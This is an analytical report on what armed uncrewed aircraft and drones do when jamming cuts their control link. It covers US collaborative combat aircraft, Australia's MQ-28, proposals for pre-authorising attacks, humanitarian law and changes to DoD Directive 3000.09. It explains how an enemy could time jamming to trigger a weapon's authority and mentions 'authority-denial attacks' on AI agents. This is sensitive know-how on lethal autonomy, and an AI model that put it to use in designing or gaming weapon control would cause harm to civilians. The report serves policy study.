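Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. The US Air Force is testing two designs, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The Air Force's official position on weapons is stricter than DARPA's was. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which the Air Force published in July 2026, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one.

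The same statement promises that the operator will keep command of the aircraft "at all times", which nobody can guarantee under jamming. The clearest official answer on what a CCA would do if it lost communications is an older one from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. He said in September 2024 that it would return to base by default, according to TWZ's *Third Marine XQ-58 Valkyrie Flight Test Uses Link 16 For Control*, and he ruled out sending aircraft to carry out "engagements uncontrolled". The Air Force does not seem to have said publicly whether that default still applies.

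Returning to base when the link is lost keeps the decision to attack with a person, but it also lets a jammer remove an aircraft from the battle without hitting it. If the aircraft turns back after only a moment, short bursts of jamming could send a whole formation home. Waiting for minutes leaves an armed aircraft flying through contested airspace with nobody in control, and at 250 metres per second it covers 7.5 km every 30 seconds.

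Kendall's answer was to keep the crewed aircraft close to the uncrewed ones and in line of sight. In free space, commands from a fighter 10 km away arrive 400 times as strong as those from an equally powerful transmitter 200 km away. TWZ notes that Link 16, a data network common across the US military, is easier to jam and detect than the stealthier links on the F-22 and F-35, but those two links cannot exchange data directly. An uncrewed aircraft that works with both fighters may therefore need a relay to translate between them.

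Software flies collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) under direction from crewed aircraft. In February 2026 software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*). In early October an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*), giving it high-level directives instead of steering it (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). F-22s will be the first fighters to direct CCAs from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

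The software has since taken on more of the tactics. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reports that CCAs using Shield AI's Hivemind flew in formation and practised fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Such tactics include choosing where to fly and when to turn, which the software could keep doing without a link, but they do not require it to decide whom to shoot.

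Other tests have relied on longer links than Kendall preferred. In May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 commanded an airborne MQ-20 Avenger over a beyond-line-of-sight connection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The MQ-20, a larger drone, was standing in for a CCA. General Atomics presented the test as progress in teaming, but such a connection gives an enemy more places to interfere.

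The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) describes weapons tests that began in February 2026 with flights carrying inert munitions. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The test showed that the aircraft could launch the missile, but not that it could shoot anything down. The Air Force's account does not identify the person who authorised the release.

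General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said after the test that CCAs can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that the pilot approves a particular shot and the aircraft then positions itself and launches, or that the pilot sets an area and a type of target and the software chooses. The Air Force's statement that a human decides on every release supports the first reading. Even then, the published policy does not cover whether the pilot's approval still stands if the link fails before the aircraft fires.

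### Australia's Ghost Bat

On 8 December 2025 the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing designed in Australia, fired an AIM-120 missile at a small uncrewed jet over the Woomera range and destroyed it. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the MQ-28 as a loyal wingman to an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft.

Boeing (2025) announced this as an "autonomous weapon engagement" that showed "end-to-end combat capabilities", but the steps it listed give people a larger role than that description suggests. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position and received authorisation to attack from the E-7A. Australia's air force chief, Stephen Chappell, gave much the same account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. The article adds that neither Boeing nor the military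 said whether the MQ-28 could have found and tracked the target alone.

The MQ-28A's AMRAAM shot took only four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. But the number of commands is a poor measure of human control, because people keep more of the decision when they identify the target and give one command to fire than when they send a hundred steering commands and the aircraft selects the target automatically.

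The MQ-28 depended on a fighter for target data and on an E-7A for permission to fire, so jamming could have left it without one or the other. Australia has not published what the aircraft must do in either case. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2025) reports that officials have not released the full control scheme or details of the data links.

Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said the day after the test that the country wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for each crewed one. In June 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled three MQ-28s, two in flight and one simulated, according to Boeing (2025). This arrangement needs fewer crews, but jamming one crewed aircraft's radio could then isolate three armed aircraft. Boeing has also flown the MQ-28 three times from a US Navy base in California. Its *MQ-28 logs first international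 flights in allied airspace* (2026) presents those flights as a demonstration of the aircraft's maturity and export potential.

The table lists the known answers. The times for the two jets are based on an assumed missile flight of 40 km at an average speed of 1 km per second.

| System | Link lost, and when | Who chooses the target | Last human decision to impact | If isolated or without a target |
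|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE in tests | Control link and satellite navigation, for long periods | A supervisor; when cut off, apparently software for new targets | Not stated; without a link, potentially the rest of the mission | Continues the mission with the other aircraft |
| US collaborative combat aircraft | Control link, when jammed | A human operator must decide on each release | About 40 seconds | Returns to base by default, according to Kendall in 2024 |
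| MQ-28 in the 2025 shot | No loss reported | The fighter identified it; the E-7A authorised the attack | About 40 seconds | Not stated |

### The Pentagon's swarm software and its new command

The Pentagon has published less about what large numbers of cheaper drones would do if they lost contact. The 2024 Autonomous Collaborative Teaming contracts were for software to coordinate such drones under jamming, but there seems to be no public rule that they must return, wait or stop attacking when isolated. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected swarms to reduce people to a supervisory role, although officials insisted that humans would always be in control. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

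The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator. According to CSIS, the group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. CSIS also found that each drone maker supplies command software that works only with its own drones. Drones from two makers might therefore fail to coordinate even without jamming. If they were jammed, one type might turn back while another continued, and their commander would have to know how each would react.

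A single organisation could impose a common rule. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy uncrewed systems and use them in operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). An internal memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and on a large scale. The quoted wording does not mention human control or lost communications.

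People could still approve individual targets for a force on that scale if it kept even a slow link. If each decision took 20 seconds, 34 people could review 1,000 strike plans in ten minutes, whereas steering 1,000 drones by hand at once would take 1,000 pilots. Sending one 25-kilobyte picture for each plan in that time would require about 330 kilobits per second in total, or seven links of the kind that DARPA told CODE's developers to expect.

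## Proposals for giving a weapon its authority before the link is lost

A person can approve a target from a still picture sent over a slow link, but not over a link that has failed completely, so someone has to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if the link fails. If that includes attacking, the weapon needs pre-authorization, meaning human permission, given before the link fails, to attack within stated limits.

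### The range of lost-link behaviours

The table runs from the most restrictive behaviour to the least.

| Behaviour | What the weapon does | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or self-destruct | Breaks off and comes down or explodes, ideally over empty ground | Nobody; there is no attack | The attacker loses the weapon, and the warhead may still hurt someone |
| Return | Flies back toward its launch point | Nobody; there is no attack | Needs working navigation and may lead the enemy to the crew |
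| Wait or climb | Circles or gains height until contact resumes | A person, once the link is back | Uses up fuel and gives defenders more time to shoot |
| Continue to a chosen target | Completes the attack that a person ordered | A person, before the link failed | Nobody can call it off |
| Attack within pre-authorized limits | Searches a set area for set kinds of target | Software, within limits that a person set | Nobody sees the target before impact |

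The order reflects how much freedom the weapon has to use force, not how much harm it may do. A drone that falls on a town with a live warhead can be more dangerous than one that flies on to a tank its pilot has marked. Climbing helps when a hill or a tree line has blocked the signal. It helps much less against a jammer on the target, because a higher drone also has a clearer line of sight to the jammer.

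Designers can combine these behaviours. A drone might climb for 30 seconds, turn for home if it still has no signal, and disarm its warhead on the way. The behaviour can also change during the flight. A drone might return if it loses contact before the pilot has marked a target, but complete the attack if it loses contact afterwards. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls this second case "last mile" autonomy, a fallback for when direct control breaks down, and argues that weapons with such a fallback are often not properly autonomous. This argument holds as long as the software cannot choose a new target if it loses the original.

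### A commander's intent for machines

Armies already use a commander's intent, which sets out the result the commander wants and the most important tasks, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails or they lose radio contact. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett proposes a machine-readable version for drones. He concentrates on the key tasks because they are the easiest part of an order to turn into software instructions. The unit would load these tasks before launch, along with details such as the positions of its own forces.

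In Corbett's example, a ground unit has a list of enemy systems, ranked by importance, and several areas where it expects to find them. Jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch. They switch to their stored tasks, fly to each area in turn and scan their video for objects on the list. If satellite navigation has also failed, a drone estimates its position from motion sensors and by mapping its surroundings. When a drone finds a match, it calculates the target's coordinates. It then flies back to where it lost contact, and on toward its operator until the link returns, so that it can report and receive new tasks.

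In this example, artillery or another unit, not the drone, attacks the target after people have received the drone's report. But Corbett notes that the drone would have had to use force if destroying the target had been one of its key tasks. The same method could therefore be used to order an attack, and whether a person approves each target depends entirely on which tasks the drone's unit loads.

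A drone that finds a truck 3 km inside the jammed area and flies back at 25 metres per second needs two minutes to get out and report it. A truck moving at 10 metres per second can travel 1.2 km in that time. Any error in the drone's estimate of its own position also carries over to the target's coordinates. The method suits guns, radars and depots that stay where they are, provided the drone can use its camera to correct that estimate. It would be of little use against the moving supply convoys that Ukraine's long-range drones attack.

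Software can also make mistakes when it translates the written order. A soldier told to clear a bridge of enemy vehicles will probably realize that an ambulance does not count, but a drone needs a list of object types. An officer would have to check that list as well as the order. According to Corbett, researchers have shown that software can extract the elements of a written intent, but little of their work concerns military orders. He adds that the necessary capabilities exist separately, but no single military system combines them.

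### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will be out of contact for a set period. It is the equivalent of an advance care directive, which patients can sign to set out which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide.

Long before the mission, a commander, lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts run the system through many simulated missions. They slow down fast events, such as a swarm's attack, and speed up slow ones, such as weeks of underwater patrol, so that people can follow each decision. They use the results to write a directive that states what the system may and may not do and what conditions trigger each action, and the commander signs it. During the mission, the system compares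 its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive. It records its actions and provides the record when contact resumes.

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain. It could set out the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather the system can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the legal obligations that apply. It could also cover the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and record-keeping. The list has no separate entry for an expiry time or for the conditions for calling off an attack, though both would fit under the permitted missions.

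Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine. Misleading or insufficient information can invalidate a patient's directive, and she argues that a commander who received only some of the relevant facts cannot be morally responsible for what follows. By that standard, a commander who never learned how often the software mistakes civilian trucks for military ones has not validly authorized its attacks.

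She acknowledges that health researchers have a good deal of evidence against advance care directives, which fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not revise the agreement. But a doctor or relative normally interprets a patient's directive in light of new facts. Nobody can do this for an isolated weapon, so a badly written directive stays in force however much the situation changes. Another difference is that a commander accepts risks to other people, whereas a patient accepts risks to his or her own body.

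Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, a directive should record the justification and make someone answerable for it. She doesn't recommend any particular weapon. Her less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

### Graduated autonomy and a default of not attacking

Colonel R. Ryan Bell wrote *Navigating the Minefield* (2025) while he was a US Army War College fellow at Duke University. The paper divides weapons into three levels, with stricter controls at each higher level. At the lowest level, a person authorizes every attack. At the middle level, the weapon attacks within limits that its operators have set, while they continue to watch. At the highest level, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further input, and Bell wants a strong presumption against using it. He calls the middle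 level "semi-autonomous", but under the US definition such a weapon would be autonomous if software picks the individual targets.

Bell would, by default, bar a weapon from attacking once it loses all communication. He would allow exceptions only for contingencies that commanders have examined and programmed in advance, within a strictly limited area and time. The weapon would also need a fail-safe, such as returning to base or deactivating itself. The commander would bear more responsibility for such an attack than for one made with a working link.

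Bell does not suggest how large the area or how long the time should be, though both affect the number of false targets. In the earlier LOCAAS estimate, a search of 160 square kilometres of farmland produced 1.6 false targets on average. With the same traffic and error rate, a search of one square kilometre would produce 0.01. A long search would raise that number, because new vehicles keep driving into the area.

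His exceptions also conflict with his own definition of meaningful human control, which includes the ability to override or abort an attack in time. Nobody can do either once jamming has cut the link. A fail-safe partly makes up for this, but only in situations that somebody foresaw.

Bell's historical examples give a further reason for caution. At the start of the First World War, naval rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned these rules for its submarines in 1915. The United States, which had supported restrictions between the wars, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the 1940s. Commanders under similar pressure might enlarge a weapon's search area or extend its time limit, which would be much easier than changing how a submarine fleet fights because it only requires changing a number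 in software.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Jamming often weakens a link without cutting it for good, so a weapon may lose and regain contact many times in one flight. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes a rule for how a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input, should change as this happens: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, a weapon would lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it fails, and regain it only when that evidence has proved reliable again.

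Evidence here can include a sound position fix, healthy sensors, a steady track of the target and a known distance from protected sites, as well as a working link. If any of these hovers around the level the software accepts, the weapon's permission may switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers avoid this in heating systems with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. The heating might start at 19 degrees and stop at 21, so that small temperature changes do not keep restarting it.

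Suppose a loitering munition may attack approved kinds of target only while its control link works, and jamming lets the link through for 2 seconds in every 30. Under a simple threshold, the munition regains its authority each time the link returns. If the rule requires 20 unbroken seconds of contact, the munition never regains its authority, because contact lasts only 2 seconds at a time. The table adds two other jamming patterns.

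| Jamming | Simple threshold | Rule requiring 20 unbroken seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Link works for 2 seconds in every 30 | Authority returns 120 times an hour, for 4 minutes in all | Authority never returns |
| One-second burst every 20 seconds | Authority for 57 minutes of each hour | Authority never returns |
| Jamming stops for good | Authority returns at once | Authority returns after 20 seconds |

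Under the simple threshold, an enemy who controls the jammer also controls when the munition may attack. The enemy could let the link through just as the camera passes over a decoy. Two seconds is too short for an operator to receive a picture, study it and object.

The strict rule also has a drawback when the jammer sends only short bursts. The link then works 95 per cent of the time, yet the munition can never attack on its own authority, and the enemy needs to jam for only three minutes in each hour. The remedy is to let an operator restore the permission directly, since the 19 seconds between bursts are long enough to send a picture and receive an answer. Oktenli allows for this by listing fresh operator input and independent confirmation, alongside lasting evidence, as ways to regain a permission. He says the right combination will differ between weapons and missions.

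He sets out a process in four parts:

- specify what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track, recommend an attack or carry one out;
- write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission;
- tie a regained permission to the evidence that earned it;
- have testers attack the recovery rule, for instance with pulsed jamming.

Tying permission to evidence would also help when a tracker jumps from one truck to another, because the permission would lapse if the software detected the jump.

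### Earlier permission and the duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook also lists this duty as customary law, which binds states that are not party to the treaty, such as the United States.

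The treaty does not specify to whom the change must become apparent. If only the operator's knowledge counts, an operator who sees nothing can never breach the duty, and armies would benefit from weapons that send back no information. A paper from the 2021 Sanremo Roundtable, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL), supports a more demanding reading. It describes the duty to take precautions as continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes through it, and assigns it to those with the authority and practical ability to act.

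After jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop the attack. It seems to follow that the people who control the weapon must set its limits before the link is lost. The commander can decide whether to launch, where the weapon may go and when its permission to attack expires. The designers can decide what it does without a link. On this reading, choosing a lost-link behaviour is a precaution, and a careless choice could breach the law even if nobody could have stopped the weapon's final dive.

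How well earlier permission works then depends largely on the age of the information behind it. Diakonia, an organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, writes that attackers cannot rely only on previous estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A simple model shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. If civilians arrive near a target at random, on average once every *T* minutes, the chance that at least one has arrived after *t* minutes is

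1 − e^(−t/T)

If civilians pass a target beside a village road at random, on average once every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one will have arrived is about 1 per cent after 20 seconds, 28 per cent after ten minutes and 98 per cent after two hours. A pilot who marks a vehicle there and loses the link 20 seconds before impact has therefore acted on information that is very likely still accurate, whereas a commander who sends a weapon to search the same road for two hours knows almost nothing about who will be there at the end.

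Commanders could use the same formula to set an expiry time. If they accept a 5 per cent chance that a civilian has arrived, permission beside the village road should expire after about 90 seconds. At a desert site where someone passes once every two days, it could last nearly two and a half hours. This fits current practice. The ICRC (2026) reports that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision, but it warns that these constraints are loosening.

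Software could take over part of the duty to cancel an attack. A commander might set the weapon to break off if its camera detects a person within 50 metres of the target. But the weapon can check only for changes that somebody thought to list, and only as well as its sensors allow. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive is harder, because it depends on the target's military value at that moment. A commander might accept some risk to a bystander to destroy a missile launcher that is about to fire, but not once the launcher is empty.

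A commander who changes his or her mind after launch may be unable to tell the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a fictional search-and-rescue drone that carries legal limits on board and refuses any manoeuvre outside them, with or without a link. If the commander revokes the mission while the link is down, the order reaches the drone only when contact returns. The delay may do little harm in a rescue, but a weapon in the same position could attack after a ceasefire. An expiry time on the weapon's authority would limit this risk because it takes effect without a message.

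The permission also reflects the judgement of whoever sets its limits. Devitt expects the officer who signs the directive to know the system intimately, and more senior officers to understand at least its main decision points. Oktenli thinks commanders need not manage every sensor threshold, as long as legal and operational reviewers examine the rules before anyone uses the weapon. An engineer who knows the radio may well be best placed to choose between 10 and 20 seconds of steady contact. But the place, duration, kinds of target and acceptable harm depend on the mission, and a commander who can only accept factory settings for these is passing on the manufacturer's judgement.

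### The sanctuary objection

If jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can protect the area around a jammer by running it continuously. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues more broadly against weapons that depend on a link. It predicts that American systems will "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord", and that the United States will fall behind Russia and China unless it builds machines that can perceive, decide and act without supervision.

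Oktenli raises the sanctuary objection himself. He replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications. Leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged, he argues, does nothing to defeat those attacks and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that designers give each weapon a useful minimum of functions under jamming. A weapon might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or return. It could also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh outside confirmation for other kinds.

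This answers only part of the objection. The weapon might still be able to attack an air-defence radar that it can recognise by both signal and camera. But a military truck among civilian ones would be safe from it while the jamming lasted, which would give a defender good reason to put trucks there. This protection would be incomplete, because cable-guided drones, artillery and munitions that home on the jammer could still strike inside the jammed area. Constant jamming also disrupts the defender's own drones. An army that has these other weapons gives up much less by accepting restrictive behaviour than one that relies on radio-controlled drones alone.

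Bell responds to a similar argument about military disadvantage by questioning whether unrestricted weapons are beneficial. He expects that a race to field them would produce unpredictable systems that an enemy could easily deceive. Zebra-striped trucks and decoys in Ukraine lend this some support, though they can also deceive a restricted weapon's software.

Designers of ordinary software face the same dilemma. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "authority-denial attacks", in which an adversary fakes signs of trouble so that an agent keeps losing its permissions. It recommends responding immediately to a well-confirmed critical failure but seeking more corroboration before acting on ambiguous behaviour. Jamming makes this advice hard to apply to weapons, because a lost link is easy to confirm but reveals little about whether the attack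 is still lawful.

### What has been tested

Nobody seems to have publicly tested any of the four proposals on a weapon. Corbett's drone is fictional, and Bell's framework is set out in a policy paper. Devitt writes that her chapter "only proposes a method", and she suggests that tools like an existing war game, which can corrupt sensor data and delay messages, could help develop directives. DARPA's CODE flights showed that aircraft can keep pursuing a commander's objectives after losing contact, but they did not test a signed directive or a rule for regaining permission.

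Oktenli has gone further, though almost entirely in simulation. His software calculates a level of authority between 0 and 1. According to *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), the inputs are the quality of the operator, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and trust in the sensors. In a research proposal submitted to DARPA, Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, gives the formula as

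A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

Here τ is trust in the sensors, G is a gate that depends on that trust, and D is a damping factor that responds to changes in it. Because the terms are multiplied, zero trust in the sensors gives zero authority, however good the operator is. The result sets the machine to one of four levels, from full autonomy to motors off. Trust has to stay high for a set time before the machine can move up a level.

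In 350 simulated runs, this system had an unsafe-action rate of 3.4 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for a simple threshold. The proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning rate allowed at the current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, the figures measure how well the software obeys its own limits, not how often a weapon would attack the wrong thing. Switching off the motors is also a much safer last resort for a ground rover than for a flying drone.

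Other simulations deal more directly with jamming. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (2026), Oktenli ran a simulated drone 250 times through five scenarios, including loss of the radio link and false satellite signals. Changes in authority took about 150 milliseconds of simulated time. His separate recovery software, described in *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), restores authority in four phases, using evidence such as the operator's confirmation and the time since the machine lost its authority. It has been tested in more than 27,000 simulated trials, but not with hardware in the loop.

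The physical test would use a small rover with $484 worth of parts. In March 2026 *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) reported that the rover was still being assembled. The DARPA proposal describes it as operational and outlines 75 runs, 15 in each of five scenarios. No results seem to have been published yet. Oktenli would accept an unsafe rate up to three times the simulated one, or about 10 per cent, as evidence that the simulation carries over to hardware. But with only 15 runs per scenario, even a scenario with no failures could have a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent.

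Tests on a rover that avoids obstacles cannot show whether a weapon over a road full of trucks would regain permission to attack at the wrong moment. Testers could find out without a warhead or a real target. They would need a drone with recognition software, a jammer that switches on and off, and a log of every moment when the software would have been allowed to attack.

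## The United States rule on lost communications

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set limits on what a weapon may do after losing its communications link. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, no country had published such a detailed policy before.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) addresses lost communications in one sentence, which covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If their communications are degraded or lost, these weapons must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

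### The 2012 sentence, phrase by phrase

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Semi-autonomous weapon systems" | Covers weapons meant to attack only what an operator has selected, and leaves out autonomous weapons |
| "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" | Covers uncrewed aircraft, vehicles, boats and submarines, but not a missile fired from a crewed jet |
| "must be designed such that" | Puts the duty on those who design and buy the weapon, not on the pilot |
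| "degraded or lost communications" | Applies to a weak link as well as a dead one, whatever the cause |
| "select and engage" | Leaves the weapon free to search, track and report |
| "previously selected by an authorized human operator" | Lets an earlier choice stand, with no time limit |

The directive binds the Pentagon and the armed services but not other agencies, such as the CIA, which Human Rights Watch points out has also used armed drones. It excludes mines, so CAPTOR and its planned replacement, Hammerhead, are probably exempt even though they select their own targets. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire. An FPV drone that a person steers all the way through a fibre-optic cable may therefore be exempt.

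The 2012 sentence covers a case that the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could miss. The definition excludes weapons that pick their own targets, but it is based on what a weapon is "intended" to attack. A designer could intend a drone to attack only marked targets and give little thought to what its software does when the link fails. The sentence made designers plan for that case, and testers could check the result by jamming the drone and watching what it did.

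The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the weapon can then choose within that group. The 2012 text does not define the term. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the term caused considerable confusion.

### Why the rule does not ban autonomous weapons

Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons that met the lost-communications condition went through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures. So did supervised systems that defended crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they did not target people. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve most other autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

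A drone programmed to hunt for new targets under jamming could not use the ordinary route, but the three officials could still approve it. They had to check that commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon would finish its attacks in the intended time or, if it could not, stop or request operator input. None of their criteria required a working link. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review, except for its legal part, for urgent military need.

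Outsiders know very little about how officials apply the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct official denial.

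### What happened to the sentence in 2023

In 2017 the Department of Defense updated titles and references in the directive but left the sentence on lost communications unchanged. In January 2023 it replaced the directive's whole text. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the sentence and mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its glossary, among the possible causes of failure.

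| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons that can skip senior review | On uncrewed platforms, must not select new targets when communications are degraded or lost | Must have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system" |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; a type of target does not count |
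| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Stops, or has to "seek" operator input before continuing | Stops, or has to "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons comply | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Who can request a waiver of senior review | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

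The 2023 text keeps part of the old rule by implication. It requires senior review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode. The review requirement also covers weapons on crewed platforms, which the 2012 sentence did not.

However, the new test depends on what the armed services intend. Just Security notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. It cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. The 2012 sentence required the designers of such a drone to make sure it would not choose a target when the link failed. Under the 2023 text, a service can avoid senior review by documenting that it does not intend to use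 the weapon autonomously. Commanders need approval to depart from the intended use, but they will be most tempted to do so when jamming is defeating their drones.

The change from "seek" to "obtain", by contrast, makes the rule stricter. Under the 2012 wording, a jammed weapon could seek an operator's input, receive no answer and continue without clearly breaking the rule. Under the 2023 wording, it has to stop unless it can finish the attack within its permitted time and area, because it cannot obtain input without a link.

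Neither Scharre's annotated copy nor Human Rights Watch's comparison discusses the removal of the lost-communications sentence. Scharre comments only on the changes he considers most significant, so he may have thought the rest of the text covered the point. Officials explained why they deleted the word "control" in several places, but they do not seem to have publicly explained why they removed this sentence. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 thought the revision imposed no major new limits and mainly turned a vague review into a usable procedure.

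Officials also have to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If American drones needed updates every six to 12 weeks, as drones in Ukraine do, someone would have to decide four to nine times a year whether an update was substantial.

### Three drones without a link

Suppose that jamming cuts off three drones after their operators have given them different orders.

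| Order | Under the 2012 text | Under the 2023 text | What the drone may attack without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this marked tank | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Only the marked tank |
| Attack any tank in this named column | Probably semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, while the column remains a distinct group | Any tank in the column |
| Attack any tank in this square | Unclear | Autonomous | Any tank in the square, if senior officials have approved or waived review of the weapon |

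The drone locked on a marked tank is the easiest case, because both the 2012 and 2023 versions list terminal guidance toward a selected target as a semi-autonomous function. Neither version limits the time between the operator's choice of target and impact. If the drone loses the tank in smoke and attacks another, that is the outcome the 2012 sentence required designers to prevent. Under the 2023 text, the change of target is a failure if it was unintended, but an autonomous mode if it was intended.

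The 2023 text's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks, so the drone sent against the column may choose which tank to hit. Just Security describes something similar in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and prioritise targets after losing the radio signal.

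The 2023 text does not settle whether drones may search for individual tanks once the column breaks up. A hypothetical case in Just Security involves a swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered to seek cover. At 5 metres per second, a tank could travel 6 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres. A drone could not distinguish the column's tanks from any others there, so in practice it would be attacking any tank in the area.

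A time limit would help because after two minutes the circle has a radius of only 600 metres and covers about 1.1 square kilometres, so a tank inside it is much more likely to be one the operator selected. The directive requires attacks to stay within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but it gives no figures.

The 2012 text left room for argument about the drone sent to the square, because an operator could have called all the tanks in the square a specific group. Scharre considers the 2023 definition the most significant clarification in the directive. The definition excludes a general class or type of target, and drawing a boundary on a map does not turn a type into a group. Particular tanks that the operator has seen in the square could still count as a group, like the column.

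Once officials have approved the drone sent to the square, it does not have to stop just because its link is jammed. The 2012 sentence would not have required it to stop either, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The strictest rule on lost links therefore applied to the drones with the least freedom to choose targets. For drones with more freedom, the safeguard is the judgement of officials, who under the 2023 text must also check that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Scharre reads the text as ruling out autonomous weapons without limits on time and area, but the permitted area could be a square with sides of 1 km or 50 km.

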